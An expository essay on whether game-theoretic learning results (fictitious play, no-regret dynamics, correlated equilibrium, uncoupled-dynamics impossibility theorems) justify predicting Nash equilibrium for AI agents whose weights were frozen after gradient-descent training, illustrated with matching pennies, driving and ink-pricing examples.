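# Does learning justify equilibrium for AI agents trained by gradient descent and deployed with frozen weights?

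## Games, equilibrium and agents with frozen weights

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. Its best-known prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Theorists have offered two main reasons to expect real players to reach an equilibrium. The players might reason their way to it, or they might reach it gradually through experience. It is unclear whether the second reason applies to the many AI agents whose training ended before they were deployed. Training shaped their behaviour, but they may no longer be learning when they interact with other players.

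### Games and best responses

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The number represents how much the player prefers that outcome, so it can stand for money, years out of prison or surviving offspring. *An Introduction to Learning in Games* (Ratliff, 2021) gives the standard payoffs for two small games that recur throughout the subject. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

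| Matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or betray the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: silent | Player 2: betray |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: silent | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1: betray | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

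A pure strategy picks one action for certain. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and its payoff is the average that results. A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against given strategies of the others. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Write *s* for the list, p_i(*s*) for player i's expected payoff under it, and p_i(*s*; r_i) for the payoff when player i alone switches to the strategy r_i. Then *s* is an equilibrium if, for every player i,

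p_i(*s*) = max over all r_i of p_i(*s*; r_i).

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both suspects betray each other. Betraying earns a suspect 0 instead of −1 if the other stays silent, and −2 instead of −3 if the other betrays. Both would be better off if both stayed silent, so an equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome.

Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better when q > 1/2 and tails when q < 1/2, so player 1 is willing to mix only when q = 1/2. The same calculation for player 2 gives the same answer, so in the only equilibrium both players toss fair coins. Against a fair coin, every strategy earns zero on average, including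 "always heads", so player 1 has no positive reason to keep mixing evenly. Harsanyi pointed out this feature of mixed equilibria, and the instability it may cause, at the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. The proof constructs a map that takes any list of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would have earned more than the current mix. Equilibria are exactly the lists that the map leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists. The map looks much like a learning rule, but the theorem does not guarantee that players who applied the map repeatedly would reach an equilibrium.

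### Why equilibrium needs a justification

The definition requires each strategy to be a best response to the strategies the others actually use, which a player does not know when choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player does not need to know, because betraying is better whatever the partner does. The player does need to know in another of Ratliff's examples, where two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise, so both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right. If one driver confidently expects "left" and the other "right", they crash even though each makes a best response to a sensible-looking belief.

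Bernheim argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) that rationality alone cannot exclude any rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable, roughly, if a player can defend it with beliefs that treat the other players as rational too. In matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ, rationality excludes nothing. Player 1 can show heads if she expects player 2 to show heads. Player 2 would show heads if he expected tails from player 1, who would show tails if she expected tails from player 2, who would show tails if he expected heads from player 1. This leads back to player 1's first choice, so every choice in the chain is a best response to a belief that the chain also justifies.

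The gap remains even if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), players with common belief in rationality will avoid any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then any action that is worse in this way once those are gone, and so on. This leaves each player one action in the prisoner's dilemma, but it removes nothing from the driving game or matching pennies. As Fudenberg and Levine note in *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009), knowledge of rationality does not coordinate the players' expectations.

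### Reasoning to equilibrium

One defence of equilibrium simply assumes the missing expectations. Nash sketched a version in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in pages that he never published elsewhere but that Kuhn and colleagues quote. Suppose that a game has a single rational prediction, that the players can work it out, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to depart from it. The prediction must then be an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would gain by departing from it. Nash called this reading "rationalistic and idealizing". It also depends on the prediction being unique. If a game has several equilibria, as the driving game does, the argument gives no way to choose among them.

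*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge that are sufficient for equilibrium. It starts with an almost trivial case, in which each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form an equilibrium. The main results replace knowledge of actions with knowledge of conjectures, the probabilities that players assign to each other's actions. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures. With three or more, the conjectures must also be common knowledge, and the players must start from a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information.

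These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach equilibrium by accident. They don't include common knowledge of rationality, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play. Even when the conditions hold, the equilibrium is in the players' conjectures about each other's actions, and not necessarily in the actions themselves. For example, if two drivers each think the other is equally likely to go left or right, their conjectures are in equilibrium, but they may still collide.

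The most demanding requirement of equilibrium is that players hold correct beliefs about each other's choices. Players who move simultaneously cannot observe those choices, so their beliefs must come from something other than reasoning. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) asked how players might come to hold correct beliefs. One possible explanation they considered was that the players had played the game many times before.

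### Reaching equilibrium by adaptation

That explanation is the second defence, and Nash's thesis also contains a version of it, called "mass action". In this version, there is a large population for each position in the game, and one member of each is repeatedly drawn at random to play. The participants need not have "full knowledge of the total structure of the game" or any skill at complex reasoning. They only gather evidence about how well each pure strategy pays. If the share of each population using each strategy is stable, then people who have learned which strategies pay best will use only those. The shares are then best responses to one another, which makes them an equilibrium. On this reading, a mixed strategy describes how a population divides among pure strategies. For example, half the members might always show heads and half always show tails, without anyone choosing at random.

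The sketch shows that if the shares are stable and the population's members have learned from experience, the population is at an equilibrium. It leaves open whether changing shares will become stable. Later theorists took up that harder problem, sometimes settling for a weaker result than Nash equilibrium. One such result is low regret, where regret measures how much better a player would have done, in hindsight, by always taking some fixed action. Another is correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions may depend on a shared signal.

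In *The Theory of Learning in Games* (1998), Fudenberg and Levine compared the two defences of equilibrium and found many conceptual and empirical problems with the explanation from introspection. They proposed instead that equilibrium emerges slowly, as players of limited rationality try to earn more while finding out how others behave. Equilibrium, if it comes, is a by-product of this process rather than the players' aim.

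Laboratory evidence gives this view some support. Fudenberg and Levine report that play is often much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first. In *Whither Game Theory* (2016), they add that equilibrium predicts badly when people have had too little time to learn about the game and their opponents, as in "beauty contest" experiments, where each participant must estimate what everyone else will choose. Other evidence is harder for this view to explain. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) observe that people never play exactly the same game repeatedly, and that equilibrium keeps some predictive power even when subjects meet a game for the first time. The usual explanation is that people carry over lessons from similar games. A learning-based case for equilibrium relies even more on such carryover when an agent's learning stopped before the game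 began, because the agent can't learn from later rounds.

### How a gradient-trained agent is made

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the agents at issue a neural network computes the policy, and a long list of numbers, the weights, determines which policy it computes. Training usually starts from random weights and needs a numerical score: a loss to reduce or a reward to increase. A program runs the network on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

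w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss L rises fastest) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a loss, the sign of the step flips. After enough steps the developer saves a copy of the weights and deploys it. The weights are then frozen, which means that nobody runs the update again and w stays the same however much money the agent makes or loses for its owner.

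Condorelli and Furlan trained two networks, one for each side of a two-player game. At every step, both networks received the payoff table of a new, randomly generated game, and each produced a mixed strategy. Each network's loss was the square of the extra payoff it could have gained by playing a best response to the other. After a billion games with two actions per player, the researchers froze the weights and tested the networks on about 130,000 new games. For each game, they measured how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, as a share of the range of payoffs, and took the larger gain. This averaged close to zero, compared with 0.26 for players who choose at random. No known theorem had guaranteed that result. The training was learning of a recognisably classical kind, since each network adjusted to an opponent that was adjusting to it, and the test games came from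 the same family as the training games.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots and most current AI agents, have a more mixed history. Their training usually has several stages:

- **Pretraining.** The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Much of the text records how people bargain, bid and compete, and some of it is game theory.
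- **Instruction tuning.** Developers continue with the same kind of loss on a smaller collection of requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces its own answers or carries out tasks, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second network that imitates human ratings, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

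After training, a model is normally used with its weights frozen. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, may hold instructions, market data and a record of everything the opponent has done so far. The model's behaviour can therefore still change in response to history, just as a simple program can copy its opponent's last move. Some researchers regard the richer responses of language models as a form of learning. These adjustments are lost when the context is gone, unless someone has stored a record and feeds it back in.

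### Two licensed pricing agents

Suppose two shops sell the same printer ink online. Each licenses a pricing agent from a software vendor, and the vendors fixed the agents' weights months earlier. Every morning each agent reads its shop's costs and recent prices and posts either a high price or a low one. If both post high, each shop earns 10 that day. If both post low, each earns 6. If they differ, the shop with the low price earns 14 and the other earns 2. A single day of this game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to post low.

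An economist predicting prices in this market would ordinarily start from equilibrium, on the grounds that sellers who price badly find out and change. Suppose the first agent posts a high price and the second posts a low one. The first shop then earns 4 a day less than it would with its best response. In Nash's population, people would see that loss and switch strategies. Here the loss appears in the shop's accounts but doesn't change the agent's weights. To justify the prediction by learning, the economist therefore has to specify what learned, when, and from whom.

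| What learned | When | From whom or what |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | In training, before the sale | Text, graders, or simulated rivals |
| The agent's behaviour, with weights fixed | During the weeks of play | The rival's posted prices |
| People whose conduct the training text records | Over years or centuries | Other people, in other markets |
| The mix of agents in use | As shops and vendors drop poor performers | Profits and sales |

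The first row is the natural place to start for the networks of Condorelli and Furlan, but not for language models, because most of their training sets them against fixed tasks or graders, not against other learners in the game they will later play. Pretraining text does not change as the model gets better at predicting it, and a software test does not adjust to the model's answers. Developers may update a grader that imitates human ratings, but they do so to improve the scoring, not because the grader earns payoffs of its own. Developers do train some agents by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. A pricing agent trained without anything of this kind can enter the market without ever having faced a rival that adjusted its prices in response.

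## How learning is said to lead players to equilibrium

The classical theorems about learning concern players who keep adjusting to one another. The players face the same game repeatedly, and each uses a rule to choose its next action based on the history of play. Some simple rules lead to Nash equilibrium in certain classes of games, while others lead to a weaker kind of equilibrium in all finite games.

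### Fictitious play

The oldest of these rules, fictitious play, began as a method of calculation. Brown described it in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, as one of several processes whose resting points solve a game. In every round, each player works out how often the opponent has used each action so far, believes the opponent will next play a mixed strategy with those frequencies, and plays a best response to it.

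In matching pennies, player 1 therefore shows the side that player 2 has shown more often, and player 2 shows the side that player 1 has shown less often. Suppose that both show heads whenever the counts are tied, as they are at the start. Each count below gives past heads first, then past tails.

| Round | Player 2's past | Player 1 shows | Player 1's past | Player 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
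| 1 | 0–0 | heads | 0–0 | heads |
| 2 | 1–0 | heads | 1–0 | tails |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads | 2–0 | tails |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | 3–0 | tails |
| 5 | 1–3 | tails | 3–1 | tails |
| 6 | 1–4 | tails | 3–2 | tails |
| 7 | 1–5 | tails | 3–3 | heads |
| 8 | 2–5 | tails | 3–4 | heads |

After 100 rounds, player 1 has shown heads 55% of the time and player 2 has shown heads 52% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are 48.3% and 50.5%. The players' beliefs are approaching the equilibrium, in which each shows heads with probability 50%. But their actions don't resemble coin tosses, because each player shows the same side in longer and longer runs, and anyone who knew the rule could predict every action.

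Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that beliefs approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The proof tracks the most that player 1 could have earned in total by playing a single action against all of player 2's past actions, and the least that player 2 could have conceded in total by playing a single action against all of player 1's. The beliefs are at equilibrium exactly when these two totals, divided by the number of rounds, are equal.

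Robinson divided the history into long blocks and argued by induction on the size of the game. If some action is never a best response during a block, play in that block is equivalent to play of a smaller game without that action, and the theorem for smaller games limits how much the gap between the totals can grow. If every action is a best response at some point in the block, all the actions' totals must be close together by the end of the block, so the gap is small. Either way, the gap divided by the number of rounds goes to zero.

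Fictitious play also leads to equilibrium in potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions, the potential, rises whenever a player gains by switching. The driving game is an example, since the drivers' common payoff is such a function. Monderer and Shapley (1996), in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, proved convergence for games with the same best responses as a game in which all players get the same payoff. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, gave a much shorter argument for a broad class of two-player potential games, using Brown's original version, in which the players update in turn rather than simultaneously. When they update in turn and there are no ties in the payoffs, every switch raises the potential. The potential can't rise forever in a finite game, so the players eventually stop switching, and they are then at a pure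 equilibrium.

Berger also notes that, in any game, if the beliefs converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. This is because an action that a player keeps using must be a best response to beliefs very near the limit, and therefore to the limit itself. In some games, though, the beliefs never converge.

Even where convergence is certain, it can be very slow. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that under fictitious play the gap in zero-sum games shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example relied on breaking ties in the way that most slows convergence. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten actions per player where no ties occur after the first round and the gap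 still shrinks no faster than 1/t^(1/3).

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed, for each whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(1/k). The game for k = 4 has 20 actions per player, and halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds. In potential games, convergence is exponentially slow in the worst case, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). These examples were specially built, and the rate in matching pennies is 1/√t. But Daskalakis and Pan observed that fictitious play had seemed a convincing explanation of why people play Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. That explanation is weak if reaching equilibrium takes more rounds than anyone will ever play.

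Players whose beliefs converge may also earn very little. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example that amounts to a driving game in which the drivers prefer different sides. They earn 1 and √2 if both keep left, √2 and 1 if both keep right, and nothing if they crash. If they start on different sides, they always switch at the same time, so they crash in every round. Their beliefs nevertheless approach a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver would earn about 0.59 a round. Each driver's belief about how often the other keeps left becomes accurate, but it doesn't account for the fact that their choices always clash.

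### Regret

Regret measures a player's results directly, whatever the player believes. Let a(t) be the player's action in round t, b(t) the actions of everyone else, and u the player's payoff. Over T rounds, the regret is

R(T) = max over k of Σ u(k, b(t)) − Σ u(a(t), b(t)),

where k runs over the player's actions and both sums run over the T rounds. The first sum is what the player would have earned by using k every time, with the others' actions left exactly as they were. The crashing drivers each have a regret of at least 0.59 per round, since either could have earned that much by picking a side and staying on it.

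In the game between the two ink shops, the low price earns 4 more than the high price whatever the rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival posts high, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival posts low. A shop's regret is therefore 4 times the number of days on which it posted high. If its average regret goes to zero, so does the share of days on which it posts high, and two such shops end up at the equilibrium of the one-day game.

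A learning procedure is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do. Hannan proved in 1957 that such procedures exist. They must use some randomness, because in matching pennies an opponent who knows a player's deterministic rule can win every round. After T rounds the player's total payoff is then −T, while at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have earned zero or more, so the average regret never falls below 1. Fictitious play is deterministic except for any random tie-breaking, and it does not guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

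### Multiplicative weights

A small change to fictitious play is enough to pass it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let G_k(t) be the total that action k would have earned in the first t rounds. Multiplicative weights gives each of the n actions a weight of 1 at the start and, after every round, multiplies the weight of action k by exp(η × what k would have earned in that round). The player then draws an action with probability proportional to its weight:

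p_k(t+1) = exp(η G_k(t)) / Σ exp(η G_j(t)), summing over all actions j.

The number η works much like the learning rate in gradient descent. Fictitious play puts all the probability on the action with the highest total, while multiplicative weights only makes that action the most likely. This is why the survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes the procedure as a soft version of fictitious play. For example, suppose a player of matching pennies scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and heads would have won 50 more rounds than tails so far. With η = 0.0235, the player shows heads with probability 0.76.

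The proof that regret stays low takes only a few lines. Let W(t) be the sum of all the weights after t rounds, so that W(0) = n. In a round where the player's expected payoff is m, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(ηm + η²/8). This is a standard inequality, known as Hoeffding's lemma, for quantities between 0 and 1. If M is the player's total expected payoff over T rounds, then

ln W(T) ≤ ln n + ηM + η²T/8.

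But W(T) is at least as large as the weight of the best single action, so ln W(T) ≥ ηG*, where G* is that action's total. Putting the two together and dividing by η gives

G* − M ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the expected regret. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln n). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the bound on average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the total expected regret is at most 59 and the average at most about 0.006.

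The proof assumes nothing about how the others choose, except that they can't see the player's random draw in advance. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) gives this kind of worst-case analysis for a forecaster who combines the predictions of several experts and wants to make not many more mistakes than the best of them. The analysis involves no opponent with payoffs of its own.

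The ink shops' payoffs span 12 units instead of 1, so the bound on regret over a year is 12 × √((365/2) ln 2), or about 135. Each day at the high price adds 4 to the regret, so a shop that used multiplicative weights would post the high price on at most about 34 days of the year, on average, whatever its rival did.

The shop can apply the rule because it sees the rival's price and can work out what the other choice would have earned. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, distinguish this full-information feedback from bandit feedback, in which players learn only the payoff of the action they took. No-regret procedures also exist for bandit feedback, but they must sometimes try actions that look inferior.

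### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Low regret is a fact about one player. When every player has it, the record of their joint play has the form of an equilibrium. Let z(a, b) be the share of the T rounds in which the player chose a and the others chose b. Grouping identical rounds together, the player's average regret for not having always played k is

Σ z(a, b) [u(k, b) − u(a, b)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. A joint distribution z is a coarse correlated equilibrium if this quantity is zero or less for every player and every k. In other words, no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others went on drawing from z. So if every player's average regret goes to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It may wander within the set without ever settling on one of them.

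This is a weak conclusion. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Their example can be adapted to the driving game by letting each driver also choose to pay a pointless toll of 0.2, which makes the actions left, right, left with toll, and right with toll. In one such equilibrium, both drivers keep left and pay half the time, and both keep right and pay the other half.

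Each driver earns 0.8. A driver who committed to "left, no toll" would meet the other on the correct side only half the time and earn 0.5. Neither driver has regret, yet both could save 0.2 every round by staying on the same side and not paying. Regret doesn't measure this loss because it compares each driver's record only with fixed actions, which would lose the benefit of coordination.

Many no-regret procedures would not lead there. Under multiplicative weights, "left with toll" always earns 0.2 less per round than "left", so after t rounds its weight is smaller by a factor of exp(0.2ηt) and it soon disappears from play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large family of procedures eliminates dominated actions in the same way. An economist can therefore predict much more by knowing which rule the players follow than by knowing only that they have low regret.

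### Correlated equilibrium

Players reach a stronger kind of equilibrium if they also avoid a more demanding sort of regret. Internal regret compares what a player earned with what the player would have earned by using k on exactly those occasions when the player actually used j. In the notation above, it is

Σ z(j, b) [u(k, b) − u(j, b)], summing over b only.

If this is zero or less for every player and every pair j and k, then z is a correlated equilibrium. This means that if an umpire draws everyone's actions from z and privately tells a player to play j, that player has no reason to play anything else. Swap regret, which allows the player to replace several actions at once, vanishes under the same conditions. The toll-paying drivers are not in a correlated equilibrium, because each would gain by switching from "left with toll" to "left".

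Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if and only if all internal regrets go to zero. They also gave a simple rule that achieves this when every player uses it. A player who has just used j calculates, for each alternative k, how much more they would have earned on average if k had replaced j in all past play. The player switches to k with probability proportional to that gain, and otherwise repeats j. Players need to know their own payoffs and the history of play, but not each other's payoffs.

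Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, reached the same result through players' beliefs. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. Suppose that each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to each forecast. In every round where player 1 chose some action j, j was a best response to the forecast, so it is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. Because the forecasts are calibrated, that average matches how often player 2 took each action in those rounds. Player 1 therefore couldn't have gained by replacing j with another action in all of them, which is the condition for correlated equilibrium. No deterministic forecasting method can stay calibrated against every possible sequence of actions, but Foster and Vohra constructed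 a randomized one that can, whatever the opponent does.

Neither result involves an umpire. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the players' shared history can take the umpire's place, because all the players observe it and base their next actions on it. For the same reason, they don't expect players to end up choosing independently, as Nash equilibrium requires. They conclude that simple procedures of this kind definitely cannot always reach a Nash equilibrium.

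### Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games

Ordinary regret is enough to reach Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Let u be player 1's payoff, so that player 2 receives −u. Let x be the average of player 1's strategies over T rounds, y the average of player 2's, and v player 1's average payoff. If player 1's average regret is at most ε₁ and player 2's is at most ε₂, then

max over k of u(k, y) ≤ v + ε₁, and min over j of u(x, j) ≥ v − ε₂.

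Player 1 can then earn at most v + ε₁ against y. Since x earns player 1 at least v − ε₂ against any strategy, including y, switching away from x against y gains player 1 at most ε₁ + ε₂. The same limit holds for player 2 by the same reasoning. If both players use multiplicative weights in matching pennies for 10,000 rounds, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, their average strategies are within about 0.012 of being best responses to each other.

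Since ε₁ and ε₂ can be made as small as one likes, the argument also shows that the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. This is von Neumann's minmax theorem, and *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives a simple proof of it in this way. The argument constrains only the averages. The strategies in the last round may be far from equilibrium, as in fictitious play, where each player shows one side of the coin for long stretches.

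In zero-sum games with many equilibria, even the averages may never settle on one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) identifies games in which fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria but keeps moving, no matter how the players break ties. Each player's gain from switching still goes to zero, so this matters little for predicting payoffs, though it matters more for predicting behaviour.

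### What the learning story assumes

A theorem supports Fudenberg and Levine's account of equilibrium as a by-product of learning only if it describes circumstances that real players could plausibly face.

Players must play the game often enough for the averages they learn from to be reliable. They also need to observe enough about how their opponents play. In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine treat full observation of the opponents' strategies after each round as the favourable case. In a game with several moves, players see only the moves that were made, so mistaken beliefs about how opponents would respond to other moves can last indefinitely. For example, a seller who is sure that a rival would undercut any price rise will never raise the price, and so will never learn that the rival would have matched it. Unless players experiment, learning can therefore settle on something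 other than a Nash equilibrium.

Players who use fictitious play or multiplicative weights also ignore how their actions affect what the opponent does later. This is short-sighted if the same two people meet repeatedly, because either might accept a loss today to influence how the other plays in future. The usual solution, as Condorelli and Furlan explain, is to assume that players meet at random in a large population, as in Nash's "mass action", so that nobody can expect to influence a future opponent.

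The ink shops don't fit this description, since the same two meet every morning. A shop that posts high for a year while its rival does the same has a regret of 4 a day, but only on the assumption that the rival would have kept its price high while being undercut. The theorems still hold, but there is less reason to expect a sensible shop to follow a no-regret rule, because each shop would earn 10 a day if both posted high and only 6 if both learned to play the one-day equilibrium.

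The hardest assumption to satisfy is that every round is the same game. In *The Theory of Learning in Games*, Fudenberg and Levine presumed that players "extrapolate across games" and called this an important reason to think learning models have some relevance to real situations. Kreps had similarly written in 1990 that the learning story would "take us very little distance outside the laboratory" if only experience with precisely the same game in the same situation counted. He proposed applying it to sequences of similar situations instead.

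None of the proofs above covers that step. They all add up payoffs from one fixed game, and they don't specify which other games are similar or how much a player's experience in one helps in another. A seller who has spent years learning to price ink may do well with toner, where customers and rivals behave in much the same way, but badly at an auction.

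## The case that the results do not carry over to frozen agents

A sceptic can object that the learning defence fails in some games even for players who never stop learning, because they do not reach Nash equilibrium. Agents with frozen weights raise a further difficulty, because their learning ended before play began.

### Shapley's cycle

Under fictitious play, beliefs approach equilibrium in zero-sum and potential games. Shapley (1964) showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that they may never do so in other games. In a simple version of his example, each player picks A, B or C. Player 1 earns 1 by picking the same letter as player 2. Player 2 earns 1 by picking the letter after player 1's, with A following C.

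| Shapley's game | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players pick each letter with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose instead that both use fictitious play, start with A, and keep their current letter whenever two letters look equally good. Player 2 soon switches to B, because player 1 has been picking A. Player 1 switches to B once it has become player 2's most common letter, which gives player 2 a reason to switch to C.

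| Rounds | Player 1 picks | Player 2 picks | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Player 1 |
| 2–3 | A | B | Player 2 |
| 4–7 | B | B | Player 1 |
| 8–14 | B | C | Player 2 |
| 15–26 | C | C | Player 1 |
| 27–45 | C | A | Player 2 |
| 46–74 | A | A | Player 1 |

The chase never ends, and each run is eventually about 47% longer than the one before. The latest complete run therefore makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep moving the averages. The share of rounds in which player 1 has picked A swings forever between about 13% and 59%.

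In every round, one of the two players earns 1, so in the long run each averages more than 0.4, compared with 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium. Neither has any lasting regret, since playing the same letter in every round would not have earned noticeably more. The record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but a prediction of Nash equilibrium would be wrong about both the players' choices and their earnings.

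### Uncoupled dynamics

A different learning rule might avoid the cycle, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that no rule in a very large class is guaranteed to lead to Nash equilibrium. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that the way a player adjusts may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what the others are doing, but not on the others' payoffs. Fictitious play and multiplicative weights are both uncoupled. The condition is natural for the ink shops, since each can see the other's prices but not its accounts.

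Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that adjust each player's strategy based on everyone's current strategies. No uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player earns 1 by choosing differently from the next player, and 0 otherwise. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities with which they use their first action. In the only equilibrium, all three equal 1/2.

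Now change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 pays a little more than the other. In the new equilibrium, player 1 uses some other probability y, which makes player 3 indifferent again, while players 2 and 3 stay at 1/2. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at y in this new game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at y in the original game, where y is wrong. If f₁ is the speed at which x₁ changes, then

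f₁(y, 1/2, 1/2) = 0 for every y close to 1/2, so ∂f₁/∂x₁ = 0 at the equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to the other two players, so the matrix of derivatives that governs small disturbances has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero. Disturbances die out in the way Hart and Mas-Colell require only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, but then the sum would have a negative real part too. The equilibrium is therefore unstable.

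Earlier impossibility results, including Shapley's, assumed roughly that players move in directions that raise their payoffs. This proof assumes only that players lack information, and nothing about their rationality. Zero-sum and potential games may be exceptions because a player's own payoffs in those games reveal something about the other player's. Condorelli and Furlan point out that their networks are not uncoupled, because each is given both players' payoffs.

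Under the simplest of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, rational players who know their own payoffs and the others' strategies are in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with uncoupled rules, which can use exactly that information but may not lead the players to equilibrium.

Some equilibria can still be stable. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) calls an equilibrium learnable if nearby play stays close to it under at least one process in which players move towards higher payoffs. In a coordination game like the driving game, "both left" and "both right" are learnable, but the third equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side at random, is not.

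### Rules that use everyone's payoffs

Giving the players more information doesn't fully solve the problem. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allowed the learning rule to depend on all the payoffs. They required the rule to be continuous and deterministic, and to leave play unchanged at every equilibrium. They also required that some quantity fall whenever play is out of equilibrium and stay constant across each connected set of equilibria. They gave a game with three actions per player for which no such rule exists.

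The equilibria of that game form a closed loop inside a strategy space that has no holes. A rule of the required kind would have to move the whole space into a thin tube around the loop while leaving the loop in place. This is impossible for the same reason that nobody can press a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing the disc or moving the rim.

The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost all games are nondegenerate. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works for any nondegenerate game, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But someone has to find that equilibrium first, so the rule is hardly a model of learning.

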